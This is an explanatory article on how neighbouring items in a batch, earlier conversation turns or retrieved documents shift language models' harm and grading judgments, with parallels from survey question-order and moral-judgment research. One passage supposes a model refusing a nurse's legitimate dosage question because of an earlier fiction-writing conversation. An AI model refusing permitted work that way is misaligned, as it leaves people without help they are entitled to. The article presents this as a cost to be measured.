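# How neighbouring requests shift a language model's harmfulness judgments

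## What does it mean for a harm judgment to depend on its neighbours?

Companies use large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to judge whether text is harmful. A platform may have a model rate its users' comments, and a chatbot has to decide whether to help with each request. In both jobs, the model usually sees other text as well, such as more comments to rate or the earlier part of a conversation. The item being judged is the target, and the other items are its neighbours. If the neighbours change, the model's judgment of the target may change too, even though the target's wording stays the same.

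In an example from school grading, Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, had Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, grade pupils' answers to science questions. One question asked how an organism's optimum condition relates to its range of tolerance. The reference answer places the optimum within the range. The pupil wrote "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", and the human grade was "correct". The model graded this answer alone (single-item grading) and then in three randomly filled batches. A batch is one prompt that holds several independent items, here 25, and asks for a verdict on each.

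| How the model met the answer | Grade | Probability of that grade |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | correct | 0.97 |
| Alone, item label renamed | correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, 14th of 25 | partly correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, item labels renamed | partly correct | 1.00 |
| Batch A, instruction reworded | partly correct | 1.00 |
| Batch B, 15th of 25 | partly correct | 0.85 |
| Batch C, 8th of 25 | correct | 1.00 |

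Moving the answer to another batch changed its grade, even though the prompt included the line "Each answer is graded on its own." Renaming the labels or rewording the instruction did not change it. The model gave the wrong grade in batch A as high a probability as the right one in batch C, so a teacher who rechecked only the doubtful grades would have missed the error. Xie and Alanwar chose the case as an illustration. The three batches differ in which other answers they contain, the order of those answers and the position of the target, so we can't tell from this case alone which of these differences mattered.

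The example of the pupil's answer also concerns grading rather than harm, but harm ratings behave similarly. When Xie and Alanwar moved social media comments to new random batches, 13 to 16% of the decisions changed in their five main models. They quote none of those comments, some of which contain hate speech, so the pupil's answer has to serve as the example.

### How a model reads its context

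A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Each new token therefore depends on both the prompt and what the model has already written. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a simple way to classify a sentence's sentiment by giving the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probability of "positive" as the next word with that of "negative". A harm rating works the same way, with digits in place of the two words.

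In Xie and Alanwar's batches the prompt lists all 25 comments and then asks for all 25 ratings, which the model writes from first to last. When it reaches the twelfth, the quantity it computes is

P(rating 12 | instructions, comments 1 to 25, ratings 1 to 11)

and when it meets the same comment alone, it computes

P(rating 12 | instructions, comment 12).

Nothing in the usual decoder-only design, in which the model reads from left to right and continues the text, makes these two expressions equal. GPT, Claude and Llama all use this design. The first expression also shows that the rest of the batch can affect the target's rating in two ways, through the texts of the other comments and through the ratings the model has already given them. Xie and Alanwar call these the text channel and the verdict channel. Even the first comment in the list has neighbours that can affect its rating, because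 the model has read the other 24 before it writes any ratings.

Training could in principle teach a model to ignore the rest of the batch, and a prompt can instruct it to, but neither guarantees that it will. These models are useful in large part because they respond to context, which is some reason to expect that neighbouring requests will affect their judgments. For example, a model often answers a question better when the prompt includes a few other questions with their answers. Jurafsky and Martin describe this as in-context learning, in which the model's parameters stay the same and only the context and the network's internal activity change. A half-finished batch similarly contains items and verdicts, but the model produced those verdicts itself and nobody has checked them.

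### Judgments, refusals and filter labels

A harmfulness judgment is a model's assessment of how harmful an item is, given as a label, a rating or a probability. In Xie and Alanwar's harm task, it is a digit from 0 (ordinary chat and criticism that attacks no one) to 4 (credible threats and encouragement of self-harm). A platform that must either keep a comment or take it down also needs a decision threshold, the level at which flagging begins. Xie and Alanwar set theirs at 2, the rating for insults or harassment aimed at a person.

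A refusal is a model's decision not to do what a request asks. Refusals often follow from harmfulness judgments, but not always. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent the two as different directions in their internal activations (the numbers a network computes on the way to its output). They describe the main test in a post of the same title. They took a harmless instruction and added a question about whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's reply from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

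The first of these findings is the stronger. "Certainly" is harder to explain away, because a model that agrees an instruction is harmful is not refusing anything. The "No" after the second push could be an unchanged judgment or just a refusal-like word, since models also use "No" to refuse, as came up in the discussion under the post. A change in refusals is therefore poor evidence, on its own, of a change in the harmfulness judgment. An earlier message might lead a model to refuse a request that it would still rate as harmless if asked.

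Safety filters, also called guardrails, are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe, and they run before or after the model that talks to the user. The filter passes its label to the surrounding software, which may block the exchange. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input filters, which see the user's query, from output filters, which see both the query and the response. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a filter that treats judging safety and detecting refusals as separate tasks, and marks a response as safe when it detects a refusal. If someone asks for a bomb recipe and the chatbot declines, the filter can correctly label the request unsafe and the response safe.

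A block by a provider's classifier can look the same to the user as a refusal by the model itself. Researchers have to distinguish the two, and Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logs them separately.

### Where neighbours come from

Developers batch messages to save money. Anthropic's developer guide *Content moderation* starts with a prompt that holds a single message, then suggests putting several messages into one prompt when moderation need not happen in real time. The sample code numbers the messages, asks Claude to list those that break the rules, and adds a reminder to analyse every one. Anthropic warns that larger batches might bring "a slight decrease in quality" and that finding the best size may take some experimentation. The warning is about quality in general and does not raise the possibility that the same message could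 get different verdicts in different batches.

The guide's cost estimate assumes posts of 100 characters, or about 29 tokens each. The instructions in the single-message prompt, which include a list of twelve forbidden categories, are several times as long as a post. A platform that sends one post per prompt pays for those instructions with every post, so putting 25 posts in each prompt saves money by including the instructions only once for all 25.

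The word "batch" can be confusing here because it has a second meaning. Anthropic's *Message Batches* describes a service for large jobs that can wait, and lists content moderation among its uses. The service handles each request independently, so comments sent through it are neighbours only if the developer has put several of them in the same request.

Earlier turns of a conversation are also neighbours. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can refer to while it writes, including its own response. Each new turn normally brings the whole conversation back as input. If the model refused a request three messages ago, both the request and the refusal are still in the input for the next message. In very long conversations, software can replace the older part with an automatic summary, and the neighbour is then a paraphrase of what the user wrote. Jordan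 calls a request cold when nothing comes before it, meaning it is the first message in a fresh conversation.

A request's neighbours can also be retrieved documents. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they search a collection of texts, such as a company's manuals or an encyclopedia, before they answer. A program called a retriever picks the few documents that best match the user's query, and a template joins them to the query in one longer prompt. As She and colleagues point out, a safety filter may then receive this longer prompt instead of the query alone. The user did not choose the documents and may never see them.

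These sources can mix. If an assistant has searched twice during a long chat, its context for the next request includes the user's earlier questions, its own earlier answers and two sets of documents.

### Separability, assimilation and contrast

Xie and Alanwar call a grader separable if it gives every item the same level in every context, so that Y(c) = Y(c′) for any two of an item's contexts c and c′, where Y(c) is the level the item receives in context c. An item's context consists of its membership (which neighbours share the prompt), the order of those neighbours, and the item's own slot. Xie and Alanwar compare separability to the common assumption in causal inference that treating one patient does not alter another's outcome. Separability is slightly stronger, since it also rules out an effect of the item's own position.

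A weaker form of separability requires only that decisions stay the same. If a comment's rating moves from level 0 to level 1 when its neighbours change, separability of ratings fails, but with a threshold of 2 the comment stays up either way. Similarly, She et al. say a filter should give the same label with and without the retrieved documents, as long as those documents do not change how safe the query is.

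Separability is about consistency, so a model can be perfectly separable and still be useless as a grader, for example if it rates every comment 0.

When a grader is not separable, its verdicts may move in a recognisable direction. Take an invented comment, "Nobody asked you, clown", and suppose that a model rates it 2 when it stands alone, just enough for a flag. Now put it among mild comments, such as thanks for a recipe and a complaint that a film was too long. Then put it among vicious ones, full of slurs and threats. Psychologists call a shift of the judgment towards the neighbours assimilation, and a shift away from them contrast. For the clown comment they would work out like this:

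| | Among mild comments | Among vicious comments |
|---|---|---|
| Assimilation | rated 1, stays up | rated 3, flagged |
| Contrast | rated 3, flagged | rated 1, stays up |

Either assimilation or contrast could lower a rating, so we need to know what the neighbours were like to tell which occurred. Some shifts will fit neither, for instance when the same neighbours in a different order produce a different rating. The pupil's answer from the opening case is a clear failure of separability, but we can't class it as assimilation or contrast without knowing how good the other 24 answers in each batch were.

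### What is at stake for the person judged

The person who wrote the clown comment sees only that it has gone, while someone else who posted the same words an hour later may find theirs still up. Anthropic advises platforms to tell users why a message was flagged and how they could rephrase it. That is sensible advice if the wording was the reason. If the rest of the batch changed the rating, an explanation that points to the wording is incomplete at best, and the user has no way to find out. An appeal may not resolve this, because a reviewer who pastes the comment into a fresh prompt could get the opposite verdict, and the model could assign that verdict just as high a probability.

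Ratings can also affect how a platform treats a user. Anthropic suggests that a platform might block high-risk queries automatically and send users with many medium-risk ones to human review. A few ratings raised by neighbouring requests could then be enough to send someone to review. More generally, Xie and Alanwar say in their ethics statement that removing a comment or grading an answer affects people, and that whoever batches such decisions should first measure how arbitrary the batching makes them.

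With chatbots, the usual loss is that someone doesn't get help they needed. If a nurse spends an hour with the model plotting a murder mystery and then asks about the maximum dose of a sedative, the model might refuse, even though it would answer the same question in a new conversation. The nurse could start one, but would first have to realise that the murder mystery caused the refusal.

Still, dependence on neighbours is sometimes justified. If someone writes that they want to hurt a flatmate and then asks about the same sedative, the model has good reason to treat the question differently. A two-word reply such as "do it" can be friendly or harmful depending on the post above it. Dependence is harder to justify in a batch filled at random, where the other comments come from strangers in unrelated threads.

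## How do earlier questions change the answers people give in surveys?

People's answers to survey questions depend on the questions before them, much as a model's judgments depend on earlier requests in a batch. Since the 1940s, survey researchers have studied this by giving random halves of a sample the same questions in opposite orders. Because the halves are random, any difference between their answers that is larger than chance would explain is due to the order.

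### Reporters, campaign money and abortion

Three American experiments have become classics. The table gives the share of people who said yes to each question.

| Question | When it came first | When it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Admit Communist reporters to the US (1948) | 37% | 73% |
| Let businesses spend money on elections (1947) | 13% | 24% |
| Let labour unions spend money on elections (1947) | 23% | 16% |
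| Allow abortion if a married woman wants no more children (1979) | 61% | 48% |
| Allow abortion if the baby may have a serious defect (1979) | 84% | 83% |

The figures come from *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018), which collects the old results and then reports repeats of two of the experiments abroad.

Hyman and Sheatsley published the 1948 reporters experiment in 1950. Support for admitting Communist reporters doubled when people were first asked whether a Communist country should admit American ones. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. According to Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, they asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters "come here and send back to their papers the news as they see it", and whether "a Communist country like Russia" should let American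 reporters do the same. The order again affected people's answers, but considerably less than in 1948.

The usual explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. Someone who has just claimed a right for their own side finds it awkward to deny it to the other side. The norm should also make people who first answer about Communist reporters less willing to say that Russia should admit American ones, and they were. Smith found this drop only among people who had refused the Communist reporters. Those who had accepted them could accept the American reporters too without being unfair. The comparison is imperfect because the order of the questions also changed how many people refused the Communist reporters.

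The campaign-money questions allow a better test of whether evenhandedness is the cause. If it is, the order should matter only where people favour one group over the other. Stark and colleagues ran the experiment with 11 new samples from ten countries. In the four samples where unions and businesses had about equal support, the order made no detectable difference. In the other seven, one group had more support, and in all of these except Iceland's, the less popular group gained support when people were asked about it second.

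The abortion result is harder to explain. Asking about birth defects first lowered support for abortion when a woman wants no more children, but the reverse order did not change the answers about birth defects. Schuman and Presser's main explanation was subtraction. People seldom ask the same thing twice, so a respondent who has already answered about birth defects may assume that the next question concerns other reasons, and those seem weaker. Another possible explanation is contrast, in which not wanting another child seems a poor reason compared with a serious birth defect.

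Subtraction should affect only people who accept birth defects as grounds for abortion, since the others have no good reason to subtract. Smith therefore split the respondents by their answer to that question. Support for the woman who wants no more children fell from 69% to 56% among those who accepted birth defects as grounds, and from 19% to 6% among those who did not. The two drops were almost the same size, though the second is a rough estimate because that group had only about 50 people in each order. Smith suggests that the earlier question may change how everybody understands the later one, because after a question about a special circumstance, people realise that the next one involves none.

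Stark and colleagues repeated the abortion experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 14 samples from 12 countries. In every country but Japan, support for abortion when a woman wants no more children was lower if the birth-defect question came first. The drop ranged from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in Germany, although in one of the two American samples it fell just short of statistical significance. The contrast and subtraction explanations both require people to see a birth defect as the better reason. In Denmark, about 91% accepted each reason when it was asked about first, yet the order effect still appeared, at 10 points. Stark and colleagues conclude that this challenges both explanations. That may be too quick for contrast, because a Dane can say yes to both questions and still think a birth defect is the better reason, which a yes-or-no answer won't show. The effect is very well established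 for a survey finding, but its cause is still disputed.

### From the question to the answer

*Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (Tourangeau and Rasinski, 1988) divides answering an attitude question into four stages. People interpret the question, retrieve relevant beliefs and feelings, combine these into a judgment, and choose a response. An earlier question can affect any of these stages. Smith's redefinition would change the interpretation, and contrast would change the judgment. Evenhandedness may affect the choice of response, when people adjust an answer they already have in order to look fair.

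In a 1987 telephone experiment in Chicago, Tourangeau and colleagues asked people about American aid to the contras, the rebels then fighting Nicaragua's government. Some people first heard statements about Vietnam, and others first heard statements about Cuba. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, reports that support for the aid was lower after the Vietnam statements. Among people who largely agreed with those statements, 42% backed the aid after hearing about Cuba but only 23% after hearing about Vietnam. Among those who agreed less, the figures were 40% and 31%. Retrieval probably explains the difference, since thinking about Vietnam brings different considerations to mind than thinking about Cuba does.

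The Chicago data fit a broader pattern. Smith examined ten order effects and found that eight appeared only, or more strongly, among people who had given a particular answer to the earlier question. Smith acknowledges that Tourangeau and colleagues mostly reported no such dependence in their own data. Smith's finding seems to favour what Xie and Alanwar call the verdict channel, in which earlier answers cause the effect, over the text channel. But people who answer differently also hold different opinions, and a survey can't easily separate the effect of having said something from the effect of believing it. An experimenter can separate the two more easily with a language model, by writing any earlier rating into the context and leaving the comments unchanged.

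In *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*, Moore (2002) sorted Gallup polls by how the answers to each of two paired questions changed when it was asked second rather than first.

| Type | Change when each question comes second | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The answers move closer together | Whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore are honest |
| Contrast | The answers move further apart | Whether Newt Gingrich and Bob Dole are honest |
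| Additive | Both answers rise | How many white people dislike black people, and the reverse |
| Subtractive | Both answers fall | Whether two disgraced baseball players should be eligible for the Hall of Fame |

In the first example, 50% of Americans called Clinton honest and trustworthy when the question about him came first, and 57% did when it followed the question about Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. Moore's scheme is useful because it requires data on both questions in both orders, but it only describes patterns and doesn't explain what causes them. The questions about unions and businesses fit "consistency". The abortion questions don't fit any of the four patterns neatly, because only one of the two answers changed.

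### The inclusion/exclusion model

The same earlier question can also have opposite effects. In *Assimilation and contrast effects in part-whole question sequences*, Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked German adults how happy they were with their marriage and with their life as a whole. They measured the correlation between the two answers, which is 0 when the answers have no linear relation and 1 when they match perfectly.

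| Format | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Life as a whole first, then marriage | 0.32 |
| Marriage first, then life as a whole | 0.67 |
| Marriage first, with a joint introduction to both questions | 0.18 |
| Marriage first, then "other aspects" of life, leaving out the relationship | 0.20 |

When the marriage question came first, people apparently drew on their marriage to judge their whole life. After a joint introduction to "two areas of life that may be important for people's overall well-being", people seem to have taken the general question to be about everything except their marriage, since the correlation was almost the same when the researchers explicitly asked about everything else.

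Schwarz and Bless (1991), in *Constructing reality and its alternatives*, add that the averages reversed. When people set their marriages aside, the unhappily married rated their lives higher and the happily married rated theirs lower. The original study found this only for the unhappily married, so the evidence for contrast is weaker than that for the change in correlation. It is also unclear how far these results generalise. Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi in which earlier questions had only small and inconsistent effects on ratings of life satisfaction.

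Schwarz and Bless built their inclusion/exclusion model to explain when each effect occurs. They assume that a person judging something forms a temporary picture of the target and also needs a standard to compare it with. Both draw on whatever comes to mind most easily, which often includes the previous question. What happens to a piece of information then depends on a series of checks:

1. Does it bear on the task? If not, the person ignores it and the judgment stays the same.
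2. Did it come to mind for an irrelevant reason, such as an earlier exercise? If so, the person leaves it out of the picture.
3. Does it belong to the target? If not, the person leaves it out.
4. Would using it repeat something already said? If so, the person leaves it out.
5. Otherwise it becomes part of the picture of the target, and the judgment moves towards it. This is assimilation.

Leaving information out of the picture of a target can produce contrast in two ways. Removing favourable information makes the picture less favourable, which affects judgments of that target only. The person may also use the excluded information as a standard of comparison, which can push judgments of other targets away from it too. Schwarz and Bless expect this second kind of contrast only when the person was already thinking about the information in terms of the quality they now have to judge.

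Their clearest demonstration used Richard von Weizsäcker, a Christian Democrat who was then the popular president of West Germany. One group had to name his party, and another had to name the office that set him apart from party politics. A third group got neither question. All three then rated Christian Democratic politicians in general, from 1 (unfavourable) to 11 (very favourable). The average was 5.2 with neither question, 6.5 after the party question and 3.4 after the office question. Other participants rated the rival Social Democrats, whose averages stayed between 6.2 and 6.3. The office question therefore led people to leave von Weizsäcker out of their impression of the Christian Democrats, but not to judge politicians in general against him.

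After recalling politicians involved in a scandal, people rated German politicians in general as less trustworthy (3.4 instead of 5.0 on an 11-point scale), but rated three particular politicians who had nothing to do with it as more trustworthy (5.6 instead of 4.9). The politicians in the scandal are members of the general group, so people include them when judging it. When people judge another individual, the politicians in the scandal can instead serve as a standard of comparison that makes that person look better. There were only eight people in each condition, so the result is suggestive at best.

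A study of drinks tested when an earlier question sets the standard for later answers. People rated how typically German wine, coffee and milk are. Those who had first estimated how often Germans drink vodka gave an average of 5.4 out of 9, while those who had estimated how often Germans drink beer gave 4.4. The three drinks seemed more German when compared with vodka. When people instead estimated the calories in vodka or beer, the averages were 4.4 and 4.5. Merely thinking of vodka did not raise the ratings, because calories have nothing to do with how German a drink is.

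Schwarz and Bless also review experiments by others that suggest when to expect each effect:

| Feature of the task | Assimilation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation of faces for rating | In pairs | One after another |
| Other items beside an ambiguous one | Moderate | Extreme |
| Source of the behaviours described | One individual | An arbitrary group of people |
| Related statements about free speech | Eight other items between them | Next to each other |
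| The judge's attention | Distracted or unmotivated | Aware of the earlier material and able to allow for it |

The last row follows from their assumption that people include information by default and that leaving it out takes effort.

The model is hard to test because nobody observes the picture in a person's head. If a judgment moves towards a neighbour, a researcher can say that the person included the neighbour in that picture, and if the judgment moves away, that the person excluded it, so the model fits either result. The model makes a testable prediction only when the researcher fixes in advance whether the neighbour belongs to the target, as with the two questions about von Weizsäcker. Most of the studies in the table came before the model, and Schwarz and Bless used it to interpret them afterwards.

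### Priming

Priming researchers make a bolder claim than researchers who study question order. They say that a concept met in one task can affect a judgment in a later, seemingly unrelated task. Srull and Wyer (1979) had people unscramble words into sentences. In one condition 80% of the sentences described hostile acts, and in another 20% did. Everyone then read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour could be seen as hostile or not, and rated him on scales from 0 to 10. People who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile, a very large effect for such a small intervention.

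For *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) coordinated laboratories that followed a protocol fixed in advance. The main analysis covered 22 laboratories and 5,610 people. Participants rated Donald 0.08 points more hostile after the mostly hostile sentences, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to 0.16. Their ratings of separate ambiguous acts shifted 0.08 points in the opposite direction, with an interval that included zero. If the effect exists in this form, it is too small to matter for a single judgment.

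This result also weakens the evidence for part of the inclusion/exclusion model. The evidence that people check for irrelevant influences comes largely from priming experiments of the same period, in which people who remembered the priming task showed contrast and people who did not remember it showed assimilation. If the basic priming effect is close to zero, there is little assimilation for awareness to reverse.

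The evidence for question-order effects is much stronger. Stark and colleagues replicated them decades later, in several languages and with samples of roughly 800 to 4,200 people. In those experiments, respondents had just answered a neighbouring question on the same subject. A related item that invites comparison can clearly shift an answer, while a few hostile words in an unrelated puzzle probably can't, or not by much. Comments in a moderation batch are closer to related survey questions, because the judge has to rate them all on the same scale.

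### Predictions for a judge who reads items in sequence

The human results give researchers predictions to test on language models, because models learn from human writing and many of the conditions concern the layout of the task, which is the same for people and models. The predictions may fail, since people may adjust an answer to seem fair or to avoid repeating themselves, and a model need not do either.

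Layout and authorship should often have opposite effects. In a batch like Xie and Alanwar's, the model reads every comment before it rates the first one, which resembles seeing the faces in pairs and favours assimilation. But the comments come from unconnected strangers, which favours contrast. In a conversation, contrast is more likely because each request gets a response before the next one arrives, as with faces shown one after another, though the requests all come from one person, which favours assimilation. The survey research doesn't show which influence is stronger in either setting.

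The severity of neighbouring comments should matter, as well as whether they are harmful. Mildly rude neighbours might raise the harm rating of a borderline comment, while death threats might lower it. An experiment that groups all harmful neighbours together could then find an average shift near zero even though both effects are large. People's ratings of misdeeds offer a closer comparison, since they also concern how bad something is.

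Borderline targets should also move more than clear ones. Smith analysed a survey that asked people six questions about feeling powerless or cheated, and also how much confidence they had in major companies. Asking the six questions first lowered the share with "a great deal" of confidence by 23 points among people in the middle of the alienation scale, but by only 6 points among the most alienated. The share rose by 12 points among the least alienated, though that group was small. Smith suspects that many people in the middle had no fixed opinion. For a comment close to the decision threshold, even a small shift would change the outcome.

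The marriage study gives a reason to be wary of simple instructions. Introducing the two questions together lowered the correlation below its level when the general question came first, so people seem to have overcorrected for the earlier question's influence. Telling a judge to treat each item separately might also cause overcorrection, or it might have no effect, as with the pupil's answer.

One question can change the answers to another without its own answers changing in return. A researcher who had swapped the two abortion questions and looked only at the answers about birth defects would have concluded that order didn't matter. So a test of whether two comments affect each other has to record both verdicts in both orders.

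## Do people judge an act as milder after seeing worse ones?

People usually judge an act as milder when they see it with worse ones, although there are exceptions. In a well-known demonstration published by the psychologist Allen Parducci in 1968, students rated how wrong various misdeeds were. One group had a list of mostly mild misdeeds, another had a list of mostly serious ones, and some acts appeared on both. Students judged these shared acts more harshly when they were on the mild list.

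In *Morality Judgments*, Birnbaum (1972) reused 16 of Parducci's acts. In a preliminary test, 81 students rated each act separately, from 1 ("not particularly bad or wrong") to 9 ("extremely evil"). Birnbaum reversed the scale for the analysis, but the table keeps the original direction, so higher numbers mean worse acts.

| Act | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dime found in a telephone booth | 1.21 | 0.68 |
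| Stealing towels from a hotel | 2.75 | 1.65 |
| Giving to a cause one doesn't believe in, to escape criticism | 4.67 | 2.27 |
| Pocketing the tip the last customer left for the waitress | 5.15 | 2.04 |
| Spreading rumours that an acquaintance is a sexual pervert | 6.73 | 0.98 |
| Poisoning a neighbour's dog because its barking is a nuisance | 8.05 | 1.46 |

The students disagreed most about acts near the middle of the scale, where ratings also have the most room to shift when the neighbouring acts change. The scale itself partly causes this pattern, because ratings near either end can't spread far in both directions.

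Pepitone and DiNubile (1976) found a similar contrast with crimes, both in how serious people thought a crime was and in how they would punish it. Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, showed students five offences from the Spanish Penal Code one at a time, each with its name and a range of jail terms. They also found contrast in how severe the offences seemed. The effect isn't fully reliable, though. In another experiment, people judged an assault or a murder and then a second case, and the severity of the crimes produced no contrast.

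### Range-frequency theory

Parducci's explanation, published in 1965, is called range-frequency theory. It assumes that people place an item by two rules at once. They stretch the scale to fit the range of items they have seen, and they also tend to use each part of the scale about equally often. The resulting judgment is

J = wR + (1 − w)F

where J runs from 0 (the bottom of the scale) to 1 (the top). R is the item's place in the range, which is its distance from the mildest item divided by the distance between the mildest and the most severe. F is its rank, which is the share of the other items that are milder. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts compared with the rank.

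This example uses an act of severity 4 and sets w at 0.5, so that range and rank count equally. Multiplying J by 4 and adding 1 turns it into a rating from 1 to 5.

| Severities on the list | R | F | J | Rating from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, **4**, 5 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 3, **4**, 7, 8, 9 | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.21 | 1.8 |

The act is equally severe in both rows, but its rating falls by more than two points. On the 0-to-4 scale that Xie and Alanwar used for comments, the ratings would be 3.0 and 0.8. With their threshold of 2, a moderator would remove the comment in the first list and leave it up in the second.

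Range and rank can also affect a rating separately. If only the most severe act on the first list changes, from 5 to 9, the act of severity 4 keeps its rank, but its R falls to 3/8 and its rating drops from 4.0 to about 3.3. When the range stays fixed at 1 to 9, a change in rank alone can change the rating. An act of severity 5 is rated 3.5 among acts of severity 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, but 2.5 among acts of severity 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9.

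People's views of their own offences also seem to depend on rank. According to *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, people believed on average that 84% of others illegally downloaded more software than they did. Their view of how serious their own downloading was depended on where they believed they ranked, not on how much they downloaded.

Taken literally, the formula gives the mildest item on any list the lowest rating, so five death threats of varying brutality would spread from 1 to 5, even though nobody would call the mildest one harmless. People know about acts that aren't on the list, and they probably include some of these in the range they use. Clear labels on the scale should also keep ratings stable. Real shifts should therefore usually be smaller than those in the table.

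The formula also allows only for contrast, but people's judgments sometimes shift in the opposite direction. Geiser, Silver and Small (2022) asked people how severely the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein should be punished for their sexual misconduct, on a scale from 0 to 10. Participants treated Weinstein's case as the worse one.

| Order | Louis CK | Weinstein | Gave both the same punishment |
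|---|---|---|---|
| Louis CK first | 4.9 | 7.8 | 6% |
| Weinstein first | 5.5 | 7.6 | 17% |

People gave Louis CK's conduct slightly more punishment when they judged it after Weinstein's, although contrast would have made it seem milder. A likely reason is that rating one offence as less bad than another can look like excusing it. People who judge the lesser offence first avoid this problem because they can condemn the second one more strongly. As with the questions about Communist reporters, people may be adjusting their answers because of how those answers would look. This example is unusual because it involves two famous men and an issue on which people feel watched. It therefore doesn't overturn the general finding of contrast, but it does show that an act won't always seem milder after a worse one.

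Contrast also depends on people treating the acts as separate. In Birnbaum's main experiments, students rated how wrong it would be to do both acts in a pair, such as pocketing the tip and poisoning the dog. The ratings were closer to the worse act than a simple average of the two would be, and 85 of the 100 students in the first experiment showed this pattern. Birnbaum adds that when people rate each act in a set separately, any consistent shift is usually towards the other acts in the set. This fits the inclusion/exclusion model, which predicts assimilation when people treat the acts as belonging together.

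### When bad cases become rare

Moderators often judge a case after seeing hundreds of others. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, studied what happens when the mix of cases changes over a long run. In one experiment, 48 Harvard students saw 800 computer-generated faces, one at a time for half a second each, and decided whether each person was a threat. The faces came from a set of 60 that ranged gradually from not very threatening to very threatening.

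Half of the students saw a constant mix, with 50% of the faces coming from the more threatening half of the set. For the other students, this share was 50% for the first 200 faces, then fell in steps to 6% from the 351st face onward. By the last 200 faces, these students were calling some faces threatening that they would have judged non-threatening at the start. The students who saw a constant mix judged the same faces the same way at the beginning and the end.

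Levari and colleagues then tested a task closer to moderation. They wrote short proposals for experiments on people, had 361 Americans rate whether each should go ahead, and used the ratings to sort 273 proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it cures itching, and record their reactions. Then 84 students acted as an ethics board, and each approved or rejected 240 proposals. For some students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students rejected more of the ambiguous proposals in their last 48 decisions than in their first 48, while those who saw a constant mix did not.

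This is contrast over a longer stretch, in the direction range-frequency theory predicts. When half of the faces are threatening, about half of what the student sees ranks below the middle face in the set, so that face's F is about 0.5. When only 6% are threatening, about 94% ranks below it and F rises to about 0.94. R stays near 0.5, because a very threatening face still appears occasionally. With w at 0.5, J goes from 0.5 to 0.72. Levari took up this explanation in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022). Other researchers have attributed the size of the shift to ordinary effects of the previous item and the previous answer, which operate even when the mix is constant. If they are right, a fall in the number of bad cases only makes those effects visible.

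People find it hard to resist the shift. Levari and colleagues tested this with a simpler task, in which students decided whether dots ranging from purple to blue were blue.

| Change to the experiment | Result when blue dots became rare |
|---|---|
| Telling people that blue dots would become less common | People still called more dots blue |
| Asking people to answer the same way if they saw a dot again | People still called more dots blue |
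| Asking the same and offering $10 to the five most consistent people | People still called more dots blue |
| Cutting the share of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually | People still called more dots blue |

When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common instead, people called fewer of the borderline dots blue. This version matches the question of whether an act seems milder after worse ones, but they ran it only with dots.

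The bonus for consistency may have helped a little, but the instruction alone apparently did not. In the researchers' statistical model, the difference from people who saw a constant mix was 22.0 with no instruction, 27.8 with the instruction alone and 15.3 with the instruction and the bonus. These coefficients don't translate directly into a percentage of dots.

The summary of the 2018 paper says that the shift occurred even when people "were instructed and paid to resist it", but that applies only to the dot studies. No one warned the students who judged faces and research proposals about the shift or paid them to resist it, so we don't know whether people can resist it in moral judgments. They might do better there, because an ethics board can write down a rule and check later cases against it, which is hard to do with a shade of blue. They might also do worse, because a moral category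 has no visible boundary.

Telling people whether they were right can reverse the direction in which their judgments shift. Airport screeners and others who search for rare targets tend to miss more of them as they become rarer, the opposite of what Levari and colleagues found. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed that feedback can account for the difference. They had people judge dots online while the share of blue ones fell from 50% to 10%. Without feedback, people became more likely to call a given dot blue, as in the earlier study. When the computer told them after every dot whether they were right, they became less likely to call a given dot blue.

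Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to keep their behaviour consistent, using whatever information they have about it. Without feedback, someone may notice that they are saying "blue" less often and begin to say it more. With feedback, the same person sees that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and becomes more cautious about saying it. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, the category widened only among people who did that part first, while those who had already done the part with feedback kept their stricter standard.

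Content moderators probably learn about few of their mistakes, and a language model gets no feedback on the items in a batch, so the result without feedback is the closer comparison for both. It is less clear whether the finding holds across social settings, since, according to *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, some findings suggest that social context shapes the effect.

### Decisions with real consequences

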